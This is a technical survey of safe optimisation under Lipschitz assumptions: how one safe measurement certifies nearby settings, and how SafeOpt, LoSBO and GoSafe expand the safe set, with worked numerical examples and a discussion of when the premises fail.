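# Lipschitz assumptions in safe optimisation: certifying nearby solutions and the effect of metric scaling

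## Searching for a better setting when a bad trial does lasting harm

Safe optimisation is the search, by experiment, for a better setting of a system when trying a bad setting does lasting harm and nobody knows beforehand which settings are bad. The setting may be the electrode pattern of a medical implant, the gains of a robot's controller or the heating schedule of a chemical reactor. One family of methods relies on a Lipschitz assumption, namely that the system's safety changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between settings. Under this assumption, one safe measurement guarantees that nearby untried settings are also safe. How far the guarantee extends depends on how one measures distance, including the units used for each variable.

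Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, took one of their test cases from spinal-cord therapy. Electrodes stimulate a rat's injured spinal cord, and the response of the leg muscles depends on the positions of the cathodes and anodes, which are described by four numbers. The therapist wants the configuration that produces the strongest muscle activity, to improve reflexes and movement. Bad configurations set the rehabilitation back and are often painful, so every configuration tried, even one tried only to learn something, has to produce a response above a threshold. Sui and colleagues compared search algorithms using recorded data from 351 stimulations at 126 distinct configurations. A standard algorithm that ignored the threshold soon chose a configuration whose response fell below it.

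A bad trial can also do lasting harm when an engineer tunes a controller. A PID controller, which is widely used in industrial automation, corrects a machine according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, and the engineer has to choose how much weight to give each. Sergeyev, Candelieri and colleagues (2019) point out in *Safe global optimization of expensive noisy black-box functions in the δ-Lipschitz framework* that a software model can supply the initial weights, but the final tuning happens on the real machine. A poor choice of weights then makes the machine overshoot its target or oscillate around it, and either can damage it beyond repair.

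Stated formally, the problem has five ingredients:

- a set D of possible settings;
- an unknown safety function f, which assigns to each setting x a number f(x), higher meaning safer;
- noisy measurements: a trial at x returns y = f(x) + noise;
- a known safety threshold h, below which a setting counts as unsafe;
- a safe seed, meaning one or more settings that the experimenter knows to be safe before the search begins.

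The experimenter chooses settings x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, one after another, and must keep f(xₜ) ≥ h on every trial t. The aim is to find the best setting in few trials.

For the rats, f is both the safety measure and the quantity to maximise, but in robotics these usually differ. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, give the example of an aggressive controller that follows its target closely on average but overshoots and exceeds the limits on its control inputs. Alongside the objective, they therefore allow several safety functions, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. Each has its own threshold, and a setting is safe only if it passes them all. The certification reasoning applies to each safety function separately, so a single f is enough to explain it.

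Sui and colleagues require the true value f(x) to stay above the threshold h, while Sergeyev and colleagues require this of the measured value y, on the ground that y is what the experimenter sees. If the noise never exceeds δ in size, guaranteeing the second condition means keeping f(x) at or above h + δ, so the two rules differ only by a shift of δ in the threshold.

### Safety constraints and ordinary constraints

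Ordinary constrained optimisation also has forbidden settings, but trying one only uses up a trial. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who tunes a controller for low energy use. Setting every gain to zero would use the least energy, so the engineer adds a limit on the tracking error. The search may break this limit any number of times, provided the final setting respects it. Trials that break it are useful because they show where the boundary is. A safe search has to do without this information because it must establish that f(x) ≥ h before the trial at x, whereas a conventional method runs the trial, then checks the constraint and reacts.

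In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez distinguish feasibility constraints from safety constraints by what happens when they are broken. A feasibility constraint describes what makes a setting usable, such as the range of an instrument, and breaking it has no serious effect. Breaking a safety constraint wrecks equipment or injures someone. A setting can be feasible and unsafe, or the reverse. They also give each problem a failure budget, the number of unsafe trials allowed before the run has to stop. In *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022), the same three researchers give the rat experiment a budget of zero. A laboratory with a few spare kits can accept a small positive budget, and the budget can be fairly large if "failure" only means that a long computer simulation crashed.

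The choice of method depends on the size of the budget. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, consider a robot that sometimes falls over without damage. Tolerating a few falls is then worthwhile because it allows bolder exploration and leads to better behaviour in the end, so a method built to avoid every fall is unsuitable.

Bunin and François (2016), in *Lipschitz Constants in Experimental Optimization*, study a less clear-cut case, a simulated reactor that makes polystyrene. The operator picks two switching times in the temperature profile to finish each batch quickly, but the average molecular weight of the product must not fall below two million grams per mole. A batch below that limit harms nobody but may go to waste, so Bunin and François still require every batch to meet it. In practice, "lasting harm" is a judgement about how serious the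 consequences are, and the mathematics of safe optimisation applies once somebody has decided to allow no unsafe trials. Many of the methods guarantee this only with high probability, allowing a small, preset chance that the run contains an unsafe trial.

### Why the search needs an assumption about f

Sui and colleagues call safe optimisation without assumptions "clearly a hopeless task". Suppose an experimenter has measured f without noise at a hundred settings and found every value far above h. For any other setting x, some function fits all hundred values and stays above h at x, while another fits them equally well but falls below h at x. Any procedure that approves x on these data would also approve it if the second function were the true one, and the trial would then do harm. Unless an assumption rules out the second function, the only settings with a guarantee are those already known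 to be safe, and the search can never leave the seed.

Ordinary optimisation has a milder form of the same difficulty. Kvasov and Sergeyev (2015) note in *Deterministic approaches for solving practical black-box global optimization problems* that no finite number of evaluations can guarantee getting near the optimum of an arbitrary function, because the function may have very high and narrow peaks. Missing a peak means losing some performance, but the worry in a safe search is a narrow pit, because the trial that finds it does the harm.

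Assuming that f is continuous does not help much, because a continuous function can still drop from any height to below h over an arbitrarily short distance. The assumption has to include a number that limits how fast f can fall.

A limit on how fast f can change is also not enough without a safe seed, a setting already known to be safe. Lowering f by the same amount everywhere doesn't change its rate of change, so at least one known setting is needed to fix the level of f. Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that simulation or expert knowledge can often supply a safe setting with poor performance, and Sergeyev and colleagues suggest the configuration in which the system is already running. Bunin and François add, reasonably, that someone whose system is not yet safe would be unlikely to make optimisation the top priority.

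### Distance and slope

A **metric** is a rule d(x, x') that gives the distance between two settings. The distance is never negative, is zero only between a setting and itself, and is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third setting is never shorter than the direct route. In a town with a street grid, walking distance and straight-line distance are two different metrics on the same set of addresses.

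A **norm** assigns a length to a list of numbers, and doubling every number doubles the length. The length of the difference between two settings is a metric, d(x, x') = ‖x − x'‖. For a walk of three blocks east and four blocks north, the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gives a length of 5, the norm that adds the two distances gives 7, and the norm that keeps only the largest gives 4.

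A function f is **Lipschitz continuous** with constant L if

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L · d(x, x') for every pair of settings x and x'.

A Lipschitz function is like a mountain path that never climbs or falls by more than one metre in five. Someone who walks 100 metres along it ends at most 20 metres higher or lower. The function can still have sharp corners. If the inequality holds for some L, it also holds for every larger number, so people speak loosely of "a" Lipschitz constant and try to find a small one. Sergeyev and colleagues give the example f(x) = sin(x)·cos(4x) between −2 and 2, for which L = 4 works, so the function changes by at most 0.4 over a step of 0.1. Bunin and François describe the constant in physical terms as the maximal sensitivity of an experimental result to changes in the settings.

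The constant L depends on the metric d, so the same function generally needs a different L if d changes. For a given d and L, if the value at a setting exceeds h by some margin, every setting within a distance of that margin divided by L is guaranteed safe.

### Prediction and uncertainty

Many safe-optimisation methods add a statistical model of f, usually a **Gaussian process**. This gives a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting x, including untried ones. It treats the values of f at any finite collection of settings as jointly normally distributed, and each new measurement updates that distribution. On a graph, μ(x) is a curve inside a shaded band whose width reflects σ(x), narrow near the measured points and wide between them.

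How quickly the band widens depends on the **kernel**, a function k(x, x') that specifies how strongly the values at two settings are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x') = exp(−d(x, x')²/2ℓ²), which equals 1 when the settings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A measurement therefore reduces uncertainty about nearby settings but has little effect on uncertainty about distant ones.

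The number ℓ is the **length scale**, the distance over which f typically varies appreciably under the model. For example, if the model starts with a prediction of 0 and an uncertainty of 1 everywhere, and one noise-free measurement gives the value 2, then the prediction one length scale away is about 1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.8. Three length scales away, the measurement has almost no effect, and the prediction is still near 0 with an uncertainty near 1.

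A **confidence bound** uses the prediction μ(x) and the uncertainty σ(x) to set limits on f(x). The lower bound is μ(x) − βσ(x) and the upper bound is μ(x) + βσ(x), where the factor β sets the width. Safety proofs require the true function to lie between these bounds at all settings and at all times in the search simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ chosen in advance (this δ is a probability, not the noise limit above). This is a stronger requirement than that of an ordinary error bar, which covers one point at a time.

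The **RKHS norm** (for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that a kernel generates) measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. The functions in this family are sums of kernel-shaped bumps, or limits of such sums, and the norm is larger for functions that require tall bumps or change direction quickly. Suppose that f must take the value +1 at one setting and −1 at another. With the squared exponential kernel, the smallest possible norm is about 1.4 if the settings are three length scales apart, 4.1 if they are half a length scale apart, and 20 if they are a tenth of a length scale apart. An upper limit on the norm therefore excludes sudden plunges, much as a Lipschitz constant does, but it is much harder to derive from what an engineer knows about a machine. Many of the proofs that confidence bounds hold assume a known limit of this kind.

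### Where the idea came from

Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, trace the use of Lipschitz constants in optimisation to 1972 papers by Shubert and Piyavskii. Shubert and Piyavskii wanted to find the global optimum of a function with many local optima. With a limit on the slope, a finite number of measured values gives a lower bound on the whole function, which limits how far the minimum can be below the lowest measured value. These methods did not consider safety and could evaluate the function anywhere. According to Fiedler and colleagues, this literature also usually assumes measurements without noise.

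Methods for handling noise came from system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models of a system from measured data. Fiedler and colleagues credit Milanese and Novara (2004) with making Lipschitz assumptions popular in that field, and cite Cooper (1995) for a similar, earlier method. Engineers using this approach assume a Lipschitz constant and a maximum size for the noise. From these they derive, without using probability, an interval that must contain the function's value at each unmeasured point. Calliess (2014) extended the approach to a wider class of functions.

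In early work on safe trials, described in a 2021 survey by Kim and colleagues, Kaji and co-workers (2009) gave evolutionary algorithms a filter that passes an untried setting if its nearest tried neighbour was safe. The filter uses distance but no limit on the slope, so it cannot guarantee safety. In 2011 Bunin, François and two co-authors used a Lipschitz constant to set a condition that every new experiment must satisfy when optimising a running chemical process. Bunin and François later said this filled a notable gap. In their account, mathematical methods enforced constraints only in the limit of many steps, methods that fit a model surface to experimental results did not protect the experiments needed to build it, and only chemical engineers worried about satisfying constraints at every experiment. A follow-up, *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization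 Schemes* (2013), discussed what the constants mean physically and how to choose them.

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in a 2015 paper by Sui and colleagues, which does not cite the chemical engineers. It introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that combines a Gaussian process with a Lipschitz constant, and it shaped most later research. Sergeyev and colleagues responded in 2019 with a version that does not use probability, for a single variable and bounded noise. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues introduced Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), whose safety depends only on the Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise. Stenger and colleagues list applications of SafeOpt and its variants to quadrotors, rotating drives and legged robots, and one application of the Lipschitz-only method to car steering control. They also note that a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz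 constant is not trivial to find in practice, and suggest estimating one by simulation or sensitivity analysis.

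## How one safe measurement certifies the points around it

Suppose that a trial at x has returned the reading y, and that the experimenter knows both a limit E on the size of the noise and a Lipschitz constant L for the metric d. Two steps then lead from the reading to settings that nobody has tried:

1. The reading is too high by at most E, so f(x) ≥ y − E.
2. On the way from x to another setting x', f falls by at most L · d(x, x'), so f(x') ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x').

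Putting the first inequality into the second gives

f(x') ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x').

If the right-hand side is at least h, then x' is safe. Solving for the distance gives the **certified radius**

r = (y − E − h) / L.

If the threshold is h = 0, the reading is y = 3, the noise bound is E = 0.5 and the Lipschitz constant is L = 2, then the true value at x is at least 2.5 and the certified radius is 2.5 / 2 = 1.25. At distance 1, the safety value is at least 0.5. At distance 2, the lower bound is −1.5, so we can't tell from this measurement whether a setting that far away is safe. A reading of 0.4 would not certify any setting, even x, because the true value there could be as low as −0.1.

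With one variable, the graph of the lower bound is a tent with its peak at x, at height y − E, and sides that fall with slope L. With more variables, it is a cone. Bunin and François use the same inequality without the noise term, and they reverse the signs because their constraint functions must stay below zero. A small enough step always satisfies their condition for a new experiment.

### LoSBO's safety rule

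Fiedler and colleagues rest the safety of LoSBO on this inequality alone. The algorithm keeps a set Sₜ of settings that it may try at trial t. The first trial comes from the safe seed S₀. After each reading, the algorithm adds whatever that reading certifies:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {x' in D : yₜ₋₁ − E − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x') ≥ h}.

They prove that if f is L-Lipschitz, the noise never exceeds E in size and every setting in S₀ is safe, then every setting the algorithm tries is safe. The proof is by induction. The settings in S₀ are safe by assumption. If every setting in Sₜ₋₁ is safe, then so is every x' in Sₜ, because either x' was already in Sₜ₋₁ or the latest reading added it, in which case f(x') ≥ yₜ₋₁ − E − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x') ≥ h. Since the algorithm only picks from Sₜ, it never tries an unsafe setting.

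Certifying a new setting uses only the latest measurement, so errors do not accumulate over successive expansions. Each expansion does, however, need a new measurement. Going from x to a third setting through one that is certified but unmeasured certifies nothing that x did not certify directly, because the distance through the intermediate setting is never shorter than the direct distance.

The proof does not use probability, so the guarantee is deterministic. It holds on every run in which the premises hold, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds with a preset probability. The errors need not be independent, average out to zero, or even be random. Calliess (2017), who works with the same kind of bounds in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, counts systematic errors such as numerical approximation as "noise" and notes that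 the error bound can also cover uncertainty about the setting itself. For instance, if a machine may apply a setting up to a distance η away from the one it was given, both the measured setting and the new one can be off by η, so the experimenter has to replace E by E + 2Lη.

The guarantee also does not depend on any statistical model. LoSBO fits a Gaussian process, but only to choose which certified setting to try next. A badly chosen kernel or confidence factor β can therefore slow the search but not make it unsafe. SafeOpt uses cones of the same slope but starts them from the Gaussian process's lower confidence bound instead of y − E, so an error in the model can make the certificate wrong.

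With several safety functions, the experimenter runs the calculation once for each. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, tuned the steering controller of a self-driving car under two constraints. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path, and after a simulated sideways disturbance it had to turn about its vertical axis no faster than 0.2 radians per second. Each constraint has its own Lipschitz constant and noise bound, so a single lap gives a separate certified radius for each. The algorithm tries a setting only if it has a certificate for both constraints, so the usable radius from that lap is the smaller of the two.

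### Why the same data cannot certify more

The certificate is conservative because it covers the worst case, in which the reading is too high by the full E and the function falls at the steepest permitted rate all the way to x'. This combination may be unlikely, and many settings outside the certified radius will be safe, but no rule that uses only the readings, L and E can guarantee that any of them are.

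To see why, suppose the experimenter has readings y₁, …, yₙ at settings x₁, …, xₙ. Each reading gives a cone. Let F be the function that follows the highest cone at every point:

F(x) = the largest of yᵢ − E − L · d(x, xᵢ), for i = 1, …, n.

The readings certify exactly those settings where F(x) ≥ h. Now consider F itself as a candidate for the true safety function.

F stays within the slope limit because each cone is L-Lipschitz, by the triangle inequality, and the maximum of several L-Lipschitz functions is also L-Lipschitz, as Sergeyev and colleagues prove for their one-variable version. At xᵢ, F is at least yᵢ − E, the height of that setting's own cone. It is at most yᵢ + E, because the true f lies on or above every cone and f(xᵢ) is at most yᵢ + E. So F could have produced the same readings with errors no larger than E.

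At any uncertified setting x', F(x') is below h. If F were the true function, the experimenter would have the same data, and the trial at x' would do harm. In the numerical example, F(x') = 2.5 − 2 · d(x, x'), which is −0.5 at distance 1.5. Knowing that a seed setting is safe does not certify x' either, because it only adds a cone that has height h at the seed and is below h everywhere else.

Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore (2019), in *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces*, prove a more general version, in which the highest downward cone and the lowest upward cone are the tightest lower and upper bounds that the data, the Lipschitz constant and the noise bound allow. When the same setting is measured repeatedly, the highest reading, not the average, therefore sets the lower bound. If the first trial at x returns 3 and a second returns 3.4, the true value must be at least 2.9, and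 the certified radius grows from 1.25 to 1.45.

Certifying a larger region requires more information about f, such as an approximate model of it. Novara and colleagues apply the cones to the difference between f and the model, and this difference may vary much more slowly than f does. Suppose that in the example it has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 instead of 2. In a region where the model predicts no change in safety, the certified radius is then 5 instead of 1.25. The larger radius is justified only if the smaller constant is right, which is a new assumption about the model's accuracy.

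### When the premises fail

The proof has five premises:

- the noise never exceeds E;
- L is at least as large as the steepest slope of f;
- the slope limit holds between every pair of settings in D;
- L and d belong to the same metric;
- f stays the same function throughout the search.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, leave it to practitioners to judge such assumptions case by case. As *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) points out, data can invalidate prior assumptions of this kind but cannot establish them. If the premises hold, two readings can differ by at most L · d(x, x') + 2E. With L = 2 and E = 0.5, readings taken half a unit apart can differ by at most 2, so a difference of 2.3 proves that at least one premise is false, but does not show which. In a safe search, the reading that exposes a false premise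 may also come from the harmful trial itself.

**Noise with rare large errors.** Sergeyev and colleagues give a one-variable example in which the experimenter ignores noise. Two readings come out above the true values, and a cone drawn from one of them covers a stretch of unsafe settings. Choosing a large E prevents this only if the noise has a limit, and normally distributed noise has none. If E is three standard deviations, a reading is too high by more than E about once in 740 trials, so a run of 100 trials has roughly a one in eight chance of including one.

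Only errors that make the reading too high are dangerous, since a reading that is too low just shrinks the radius. A single reading that is too high can permanently add unsafe settings to Sₜ, because LoSBO never removes a setting from it. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the highest reading sets the bound and each extra trial is another chance for an outlier.

Menn and colleagues met this problem on the test track, where faults in the communication protocol transmitted some false data points. These influenced the optimisation, and the researchers identified them from the logs afterwards. The car still broke neither constraint, in 15 trials with one controller parameter or in 13 with three, and they describe the method as robust to the false measurements. This is encouraging, but the proof doesn't guarantee it, because a reading that is too high by more than the noise bound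 can certify an unsafe setting, which the algorithm may or may not then try. If the noise has no hard limit, the alternative is a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) develops one that covers several kinds of noise.

Suppose the experimenter in the numerical example uses L = 2, which is too small because f falls with slope 4. Starting from 2.5, f can reach the threshold at distance 0.625, so the outer half of the certified radius may be unsafe.

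Suppose f equals 3 at every setting below 1 and −1 from 1 onwards, a step that might occur when a machine switches to another operating mode. No finite L is valid, because even a very large one fails once the search takes a reading close enough to the step. *Control of nonlinear systems* suggests a partial remedy, which is to treat f as a Lipschitz function plus a bounded jump and count the jump as part of the noise. A safety certificate must then subtract the jump twice, once because it may have raised the reading at x and once because it may lower the value at x'. Together these subtractions equal the full height of the step. Here that is 4, which exceeds the whole margin of 2.5, so the reading certifies nothing. The remedy works only for steps smaller than the margin.

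**A pit narrower than the grid spacing.** Suppose an engineer simulates f at 0, 0.1, 0.2, up to 1, and finds the value 3 every time. Between 0.53 and 0.57, however, there is a V-shaped pit that reaches down to −1. The function's Lipschitz constant is 200, but the simulated values suggest a constant of zero. The pit is harmless as long as the search and the machine keep exactly to the grid, because the Lipschitz assumption concerns only pairs of settings in D. It becomes dangerous if someone refines the grid, or if the machine applies 0.55 when commanded to apply 0.5.

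The function f(x) = √x, for x from 0 to 1, is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows without limit as x approaches 0. Suppose the safety threshold is h = 0.1 and a noise-free measurement at x = 0.25 gives 0.5. If L is set to 1, the exact slope at that point, the certified radius is 0.4, which covers everything down to x = 0. But f is below the threshold for every x smaller than 0.01. The certificate fails because the slope is greater than 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.25.

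If L = 2 per minute of heating time but the program stores times in hours, a radius of 1.25 minutes is applied as 1.25 hours, and the search can go sixty times too far.

Tools wear out and tissue changes, so a safe setting may become unsafe over time. The proof still works if the experimenter can also bound how fast f falls over time. In the example, with a bound of 0.1 per hour, the certified radius shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75 after ten hours and reaches zero after twenty-five. The algorithm would then have to withdraw old certificates, which LoSBO's rule does not do.

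### Weaker assumptions that support the same proof

The induction uses the Lipschitz condition only once, to bound how far f can drop between a measured setting and an untried one. Fiedler and colleagues point out that any bound of the form f(x') ≥ f(x) − φ(d(x, x')) works, where φ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with φ(0) = 0. The certified radius is then the distance at which φ equals the margin y − E − h.

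The most familiar case is **Hölder continuity**, where φ(d) = C · d^α for a constant C and an exponent α between 0 and 1. The radius becomes ((y − E − h)/C)^(1/α). This condition handles the square-root example, because √x satisfies it with C = 1 and α = ½. The reading of 0.5 at x = 0.25 now certifies a radius of 0.4² = 0.16, which covers the settings from 0.09 to 0.41, all of which are safe. Progress is slow near the threshold, however, since a margin of 0.1 gives a radius of only 0.01. Calliess observes that d^α is a valid distance whenever d is, so a Hölder function is a Lipschitz function under a different metric.

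With an ordinary metric, limiting only how fast f falls is equivalent to the Lipschitz condition, because a rise from x to x' is a fall from x' to x over the same distance. A one-sided limit helps when it depends on the direction in which x changes. Suppose an engineer knows that raising a reactor's temperature lowers its safety value by at most 2 per degree, and that cooling it never lowers the value. The reading in the numerical example then certifies temperatures up to 1.25 degrees higher and every cooler temperature in the range.

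Fiedler and colleagues also allow different noise limits for positive and negative errors, and let both vary with the setting and over time. Only the limit on positive errors affects the certificate. If a sensor may read 1 too low but never more than 0.1 too high, the effective E is 0.1, and a reading of 3 certifies a radius of 1.45.

### Doubling the noise bound to avoid false alarms

Let B be the true limit on the noise. The proposition holds with E = B, but Fiedler and colleagues set E = 2B in their experiments because a safe search often tries settings at the edge of the certified set. With E = B, f may be only just above h there, so negative noise can push the reading below h even though the setting is safe. The operator can't tell this from a real violation and may trigger an emergency stop.

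With E = 2B, the algorithm adds x' only if y − 2B − L · d(x, x') ≥ h. Since f(x) ≥ y − B, this implies f(x') ≥ h + B, so a reading at x' can never fall below h. Sergeyev and colleagues subtract the same 2B for a different reason, as they define safety by the reading itself. Compared with E = B, each certified radius shrinks by B/L, from 1.25 to 1 in the numerical example. Fiedler and colleagues let the user choose E anywhere from B to 2B, weighing slower exploration against the harm of a false alarm. Another advantage of 2B is that a reading below h at a newly certified setting shows that at least one of the premises is false, since noise within the stated limit cannot explain it.

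## How the set of certified points grows, and where it stops

SafeOpt and LoSBO both repeat the certification after every trial, so the safe set spreads outwards from the seed. SafeOpt bases its cones on a model that pools all the readings, while LoSBO bases each cone on a single reading. This difference affects what can be proved about how far the search gets.

Fiedler and colleagues write out the original SafeOpt algorithm as a loop. On trial t, it goes through five steps:

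1. For every setting x, compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) from the readings so far and intersect it with all earlier intervals for x. Call the ends of the result lowₜ(x) and upₜ(x). At a seed setting, the lower end starts at h.
2. Update the safe set: Sₜ contains every x' for which some x in Sₜ₋₁ satisfies lowₜ(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h.
3. Find the **maximisers** Mₜ, the settings in Sₜ that might be the best. A setting x qualifies if upₜ(x) is at least as large as the highest lower bound anywhere in Sₜ.
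4. Find the **expanders** Gₜ, the settings in Sₜ whose measurement might certify something new. A setting x qualifies if upₜ(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h for some x' outside Sₜ.
5. Try the setting in Mₜ or Gₜ with the widest interval, upₜ(x) − lowₜ(x).

Steps 2 and 4 use the same cone, but step 2 starts it from the lowest possible value of f(x) and step 4 from the highest. The intersection in step 1 prevents lower bounds from falling, so a certified setting stays certified. When the trials run out, the user takes the setting with the highest lower bound.

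Berkenkamp and colleagues restrict the search to Mₜ and Gₜ because trying the most uncertain setting in the whole safe set would waste effort learning f in places that can neither hold the optimum nor extend the safe set. The restricted search explores almost exclusively at first, since the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe set. It starts to alternate between exploring and optimising once readings near the edge come close to the threshold.

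### A run on eleven settings

Take settings numbered 0 to 10, a threshold of h = 0 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 per step. The true values, which the experimenter doesn't know, are these:

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The function f is both the safety function and the objective. Setting 2 is the safe seed, setting 7 is the only unsafe setting, and setting 10 is the best. The Gaussian process uses a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of two steps, starts from a prediction of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, and has β = 3. The noise is negligible.

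The first trial has to be at 2, the only certified setting, and it returns 1.4. The slope limit then certifies every setting within 1.4 steps, so the safe set becomes {1, 2, 3}. At both 1 and 3, the model gives an interval from −0.18 to 2.65. This interval alone would not have certified either setting, because its lower bound is below the threshold. Both settings are maximisers and expanders with equally wide intervals, so the algorithm may try either next.

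Suppose it tries 3, which returns 2.1. The safe set grows to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and the third round looks like this:

| Setting | Interval | Width | Maximiser | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.18 to 1.45 | 1.6 | no | yes |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 | no | no |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1.32 to 3.09 | 1.8 | yes | yes |
| 5 | −0.27 to 3.29 | 3.6 | yes | yes |

Setting 1 can't be the best, since its value is at most 1.45 and setting 3 has already returned 2.1. It remains a candidate because a value of 1 or more would certify setting 0. Setting 4 has a lower bound of 1.32 without any trial, which would be enough to certify setting 5, but LoSBO would need a reading at 4 to do so.

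The algorithm tries 5, which has the widest interval, and gets 1.2. This certifies 6 with 0.2 to spare. It then tries 6, which returns 0.3, too little to certify 7. A trial at 1 returns 0.8, too little to certify 0, and a trial at 4 returns 2.0, which leaves 3 as the best setting found. All six trials were safe, but the search missed the best setting and never certified 0, 8, 9 or 10, which are also safe.

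### The reachable safe set and SafeOpt's theorem

No amount of further measurement would have helped, because even exact knowledge of f at settings 1 to 6 certifies nothing else. Berkenkamp and colleagues define this limit by asking what an algorithm could certify if it knew f to within an accuracy ε at every setting in a safe set S. With a single safety function, one round of expansion gives

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : f(x') − ε − L · d(x, x') ≥ h for some x' in S}.

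Repeating the operation from the seed S₀ until the set stops changing gives the **reachable safe set**, R̄_ε(S₀). In the example, this set is {1, …, 6} for ε = 0. It shrinks to {1, …, 5} for ε = 0.3, because a value of 1.2 known only to within 0.3 no longer certifies a setting one step away.

The grid's spacing also affects which settings the search can certify. If the experimenter had kept only the even settings, the reading of 1.4 at setting 2 could not have certified setting 4, two steps away, and the search would never have left the seed. On a grid of half steps, if f is linear between the values in the table, setting 1 certifies 0.5, where f is 0.6, and 0.5 then certifies 0. Many small steps can therefore get closer to the edge of the safe region than a few large ones, though each may require a trial.

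SafeOpt's theorem compares the algorithm with this set. In the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues prove, two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- every setting that the algorithm tries is safe;
- after a finite number of trials n*, the setting it recommends has a value within ε of the best value in R̄_ε(S₀).

For ε = 0.3, the best value in the example's reachable set is 2.1, so the theorem guarantees a setting with a value of at least 1.8. The guarantee does not extend to the value of 2.6 at setting 10.

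For a single function, n* is the first n at which

n / (βₙ² γₙ) ≥ C · (N + 1) / ε².

Here N is the number of settings in R̄_0(S₀), C depends only on the noise, and γₙ is the most information that n measurements could yield about f under the chosen kernel. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side, and doubling the number of reachable settings roughly doubles it. The left-hand side has to keep growing with n for the inequality ever to hold, which requires γₙ to grow slowly. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that γₙ does grow slowly for many common kernels, but Fiedler and colleagues call the guarantee "conditional" because it depends on this requirement.

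Both statements also assume that β is calculated from a known bound on the RKHS norm. The example instead uses β = 3, a typical choice in practice that the theorem does not cover.

### Why LoSBO has no matching guarantee

SafeOpt provably reaches the edge of the reachable safe set. Each trial tests the most uncertain maximiser or expander, so the intervals of these settings keep shrinking. As they shrink, the lower bounds approach the true values and certify whatever the true values can certify. After enough trials, either the safe set has grown or none of these intervals is wider than ε. The safe set can grow only a finite number of times, so the process ends.

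In LoSBO, the model's intervals no longer determine the safe set, so the argument no longer holds. Repeated trials at a setting narrow the model's interval there, but the certificate still subtracts the full noise bound E from a single reading. Suppose that E is 0.3 in the example, while the actual errors never exceed 0.05. The highest possible reading at setting 5 is then 1.25. Subtracting E leaves 0.95, which is below the 1 needed to certify setting 6, so 6 stays uncertified however often the experimenter repeats the trial. The model's estimate of f(5) is meanwhile close to 1.2 and setting 5 still counts as an expander, so the search may keep returning to it. SafeOpt would certify setting 6 from the same readings because it pools them.

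Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are pathological cases in which LoSBO fails to explore properly, though they saw none in extensive experiments. They left an exploration guarantee to future work. They think the gap matters little in practice because the user can adjust β if the algorithm explores poorly. Adjusting β helps if the model is wrong about which settings are worth trying, but not in the case above, where the obstacle is a noise bound that is larger than necessary.

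### A second safe region behind an unsafe gap

Settings 8, 9 and 10 in the example are out of reach because setting 7, which is unsafe, is in the way. A cone that starts at 6 or below and covers any of them must also cover 7, which is nearer, and no valid cone can cover an unsafe setting. A finer grid or more accurate measurements would not change this. With two or more variables, the search can go around an unsafe patch, but it cannot cross an unsafe band that completely separates two regions. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) state formally in *GoSafeOpt* that if SafeOpt cannot reach the best safe setting from the seed at the start, that setting never becomes reachable.

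Certifying the far side requires information beyond safe readings on the near side, such as what happens during a trial. SafeOpt treats a trial as a black box in which the experimenter picks a setting and learns afterwards how safe it was. But a robot usually takes some time to reach an unsafe state, and an operator who notices the danger early enough can switch to another controller.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, turn this idea into an algorithm. They extend the safe set from controller settings to pairs, each made up of a controller setting and a state in which the system starts, such as a set of joint angles and speeds. A pair is safe if the system, started in that state under that controller, never breaks a constraint. The search has three stages:

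1. Run SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it can neither extend the safe set nor improve the best setting.
2. Try certified pairs with other starting states, to learn from which states a known controller can still keep the system safe.
3. Try controller settings from outside the safe set. If the state reaches the border of the region in which a safe controller is known, switch to that controller.

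If the third stage completes a trial without switching, the new setting is safe, and the algorithm returns to the first stage to explore around it. An interrupted trial doesn't show that the new setting is unsafe, because the system might have recovered without the switch. The algorithm therefore keeps a list of interrupted trials and may repeat one when it has learned more backups.

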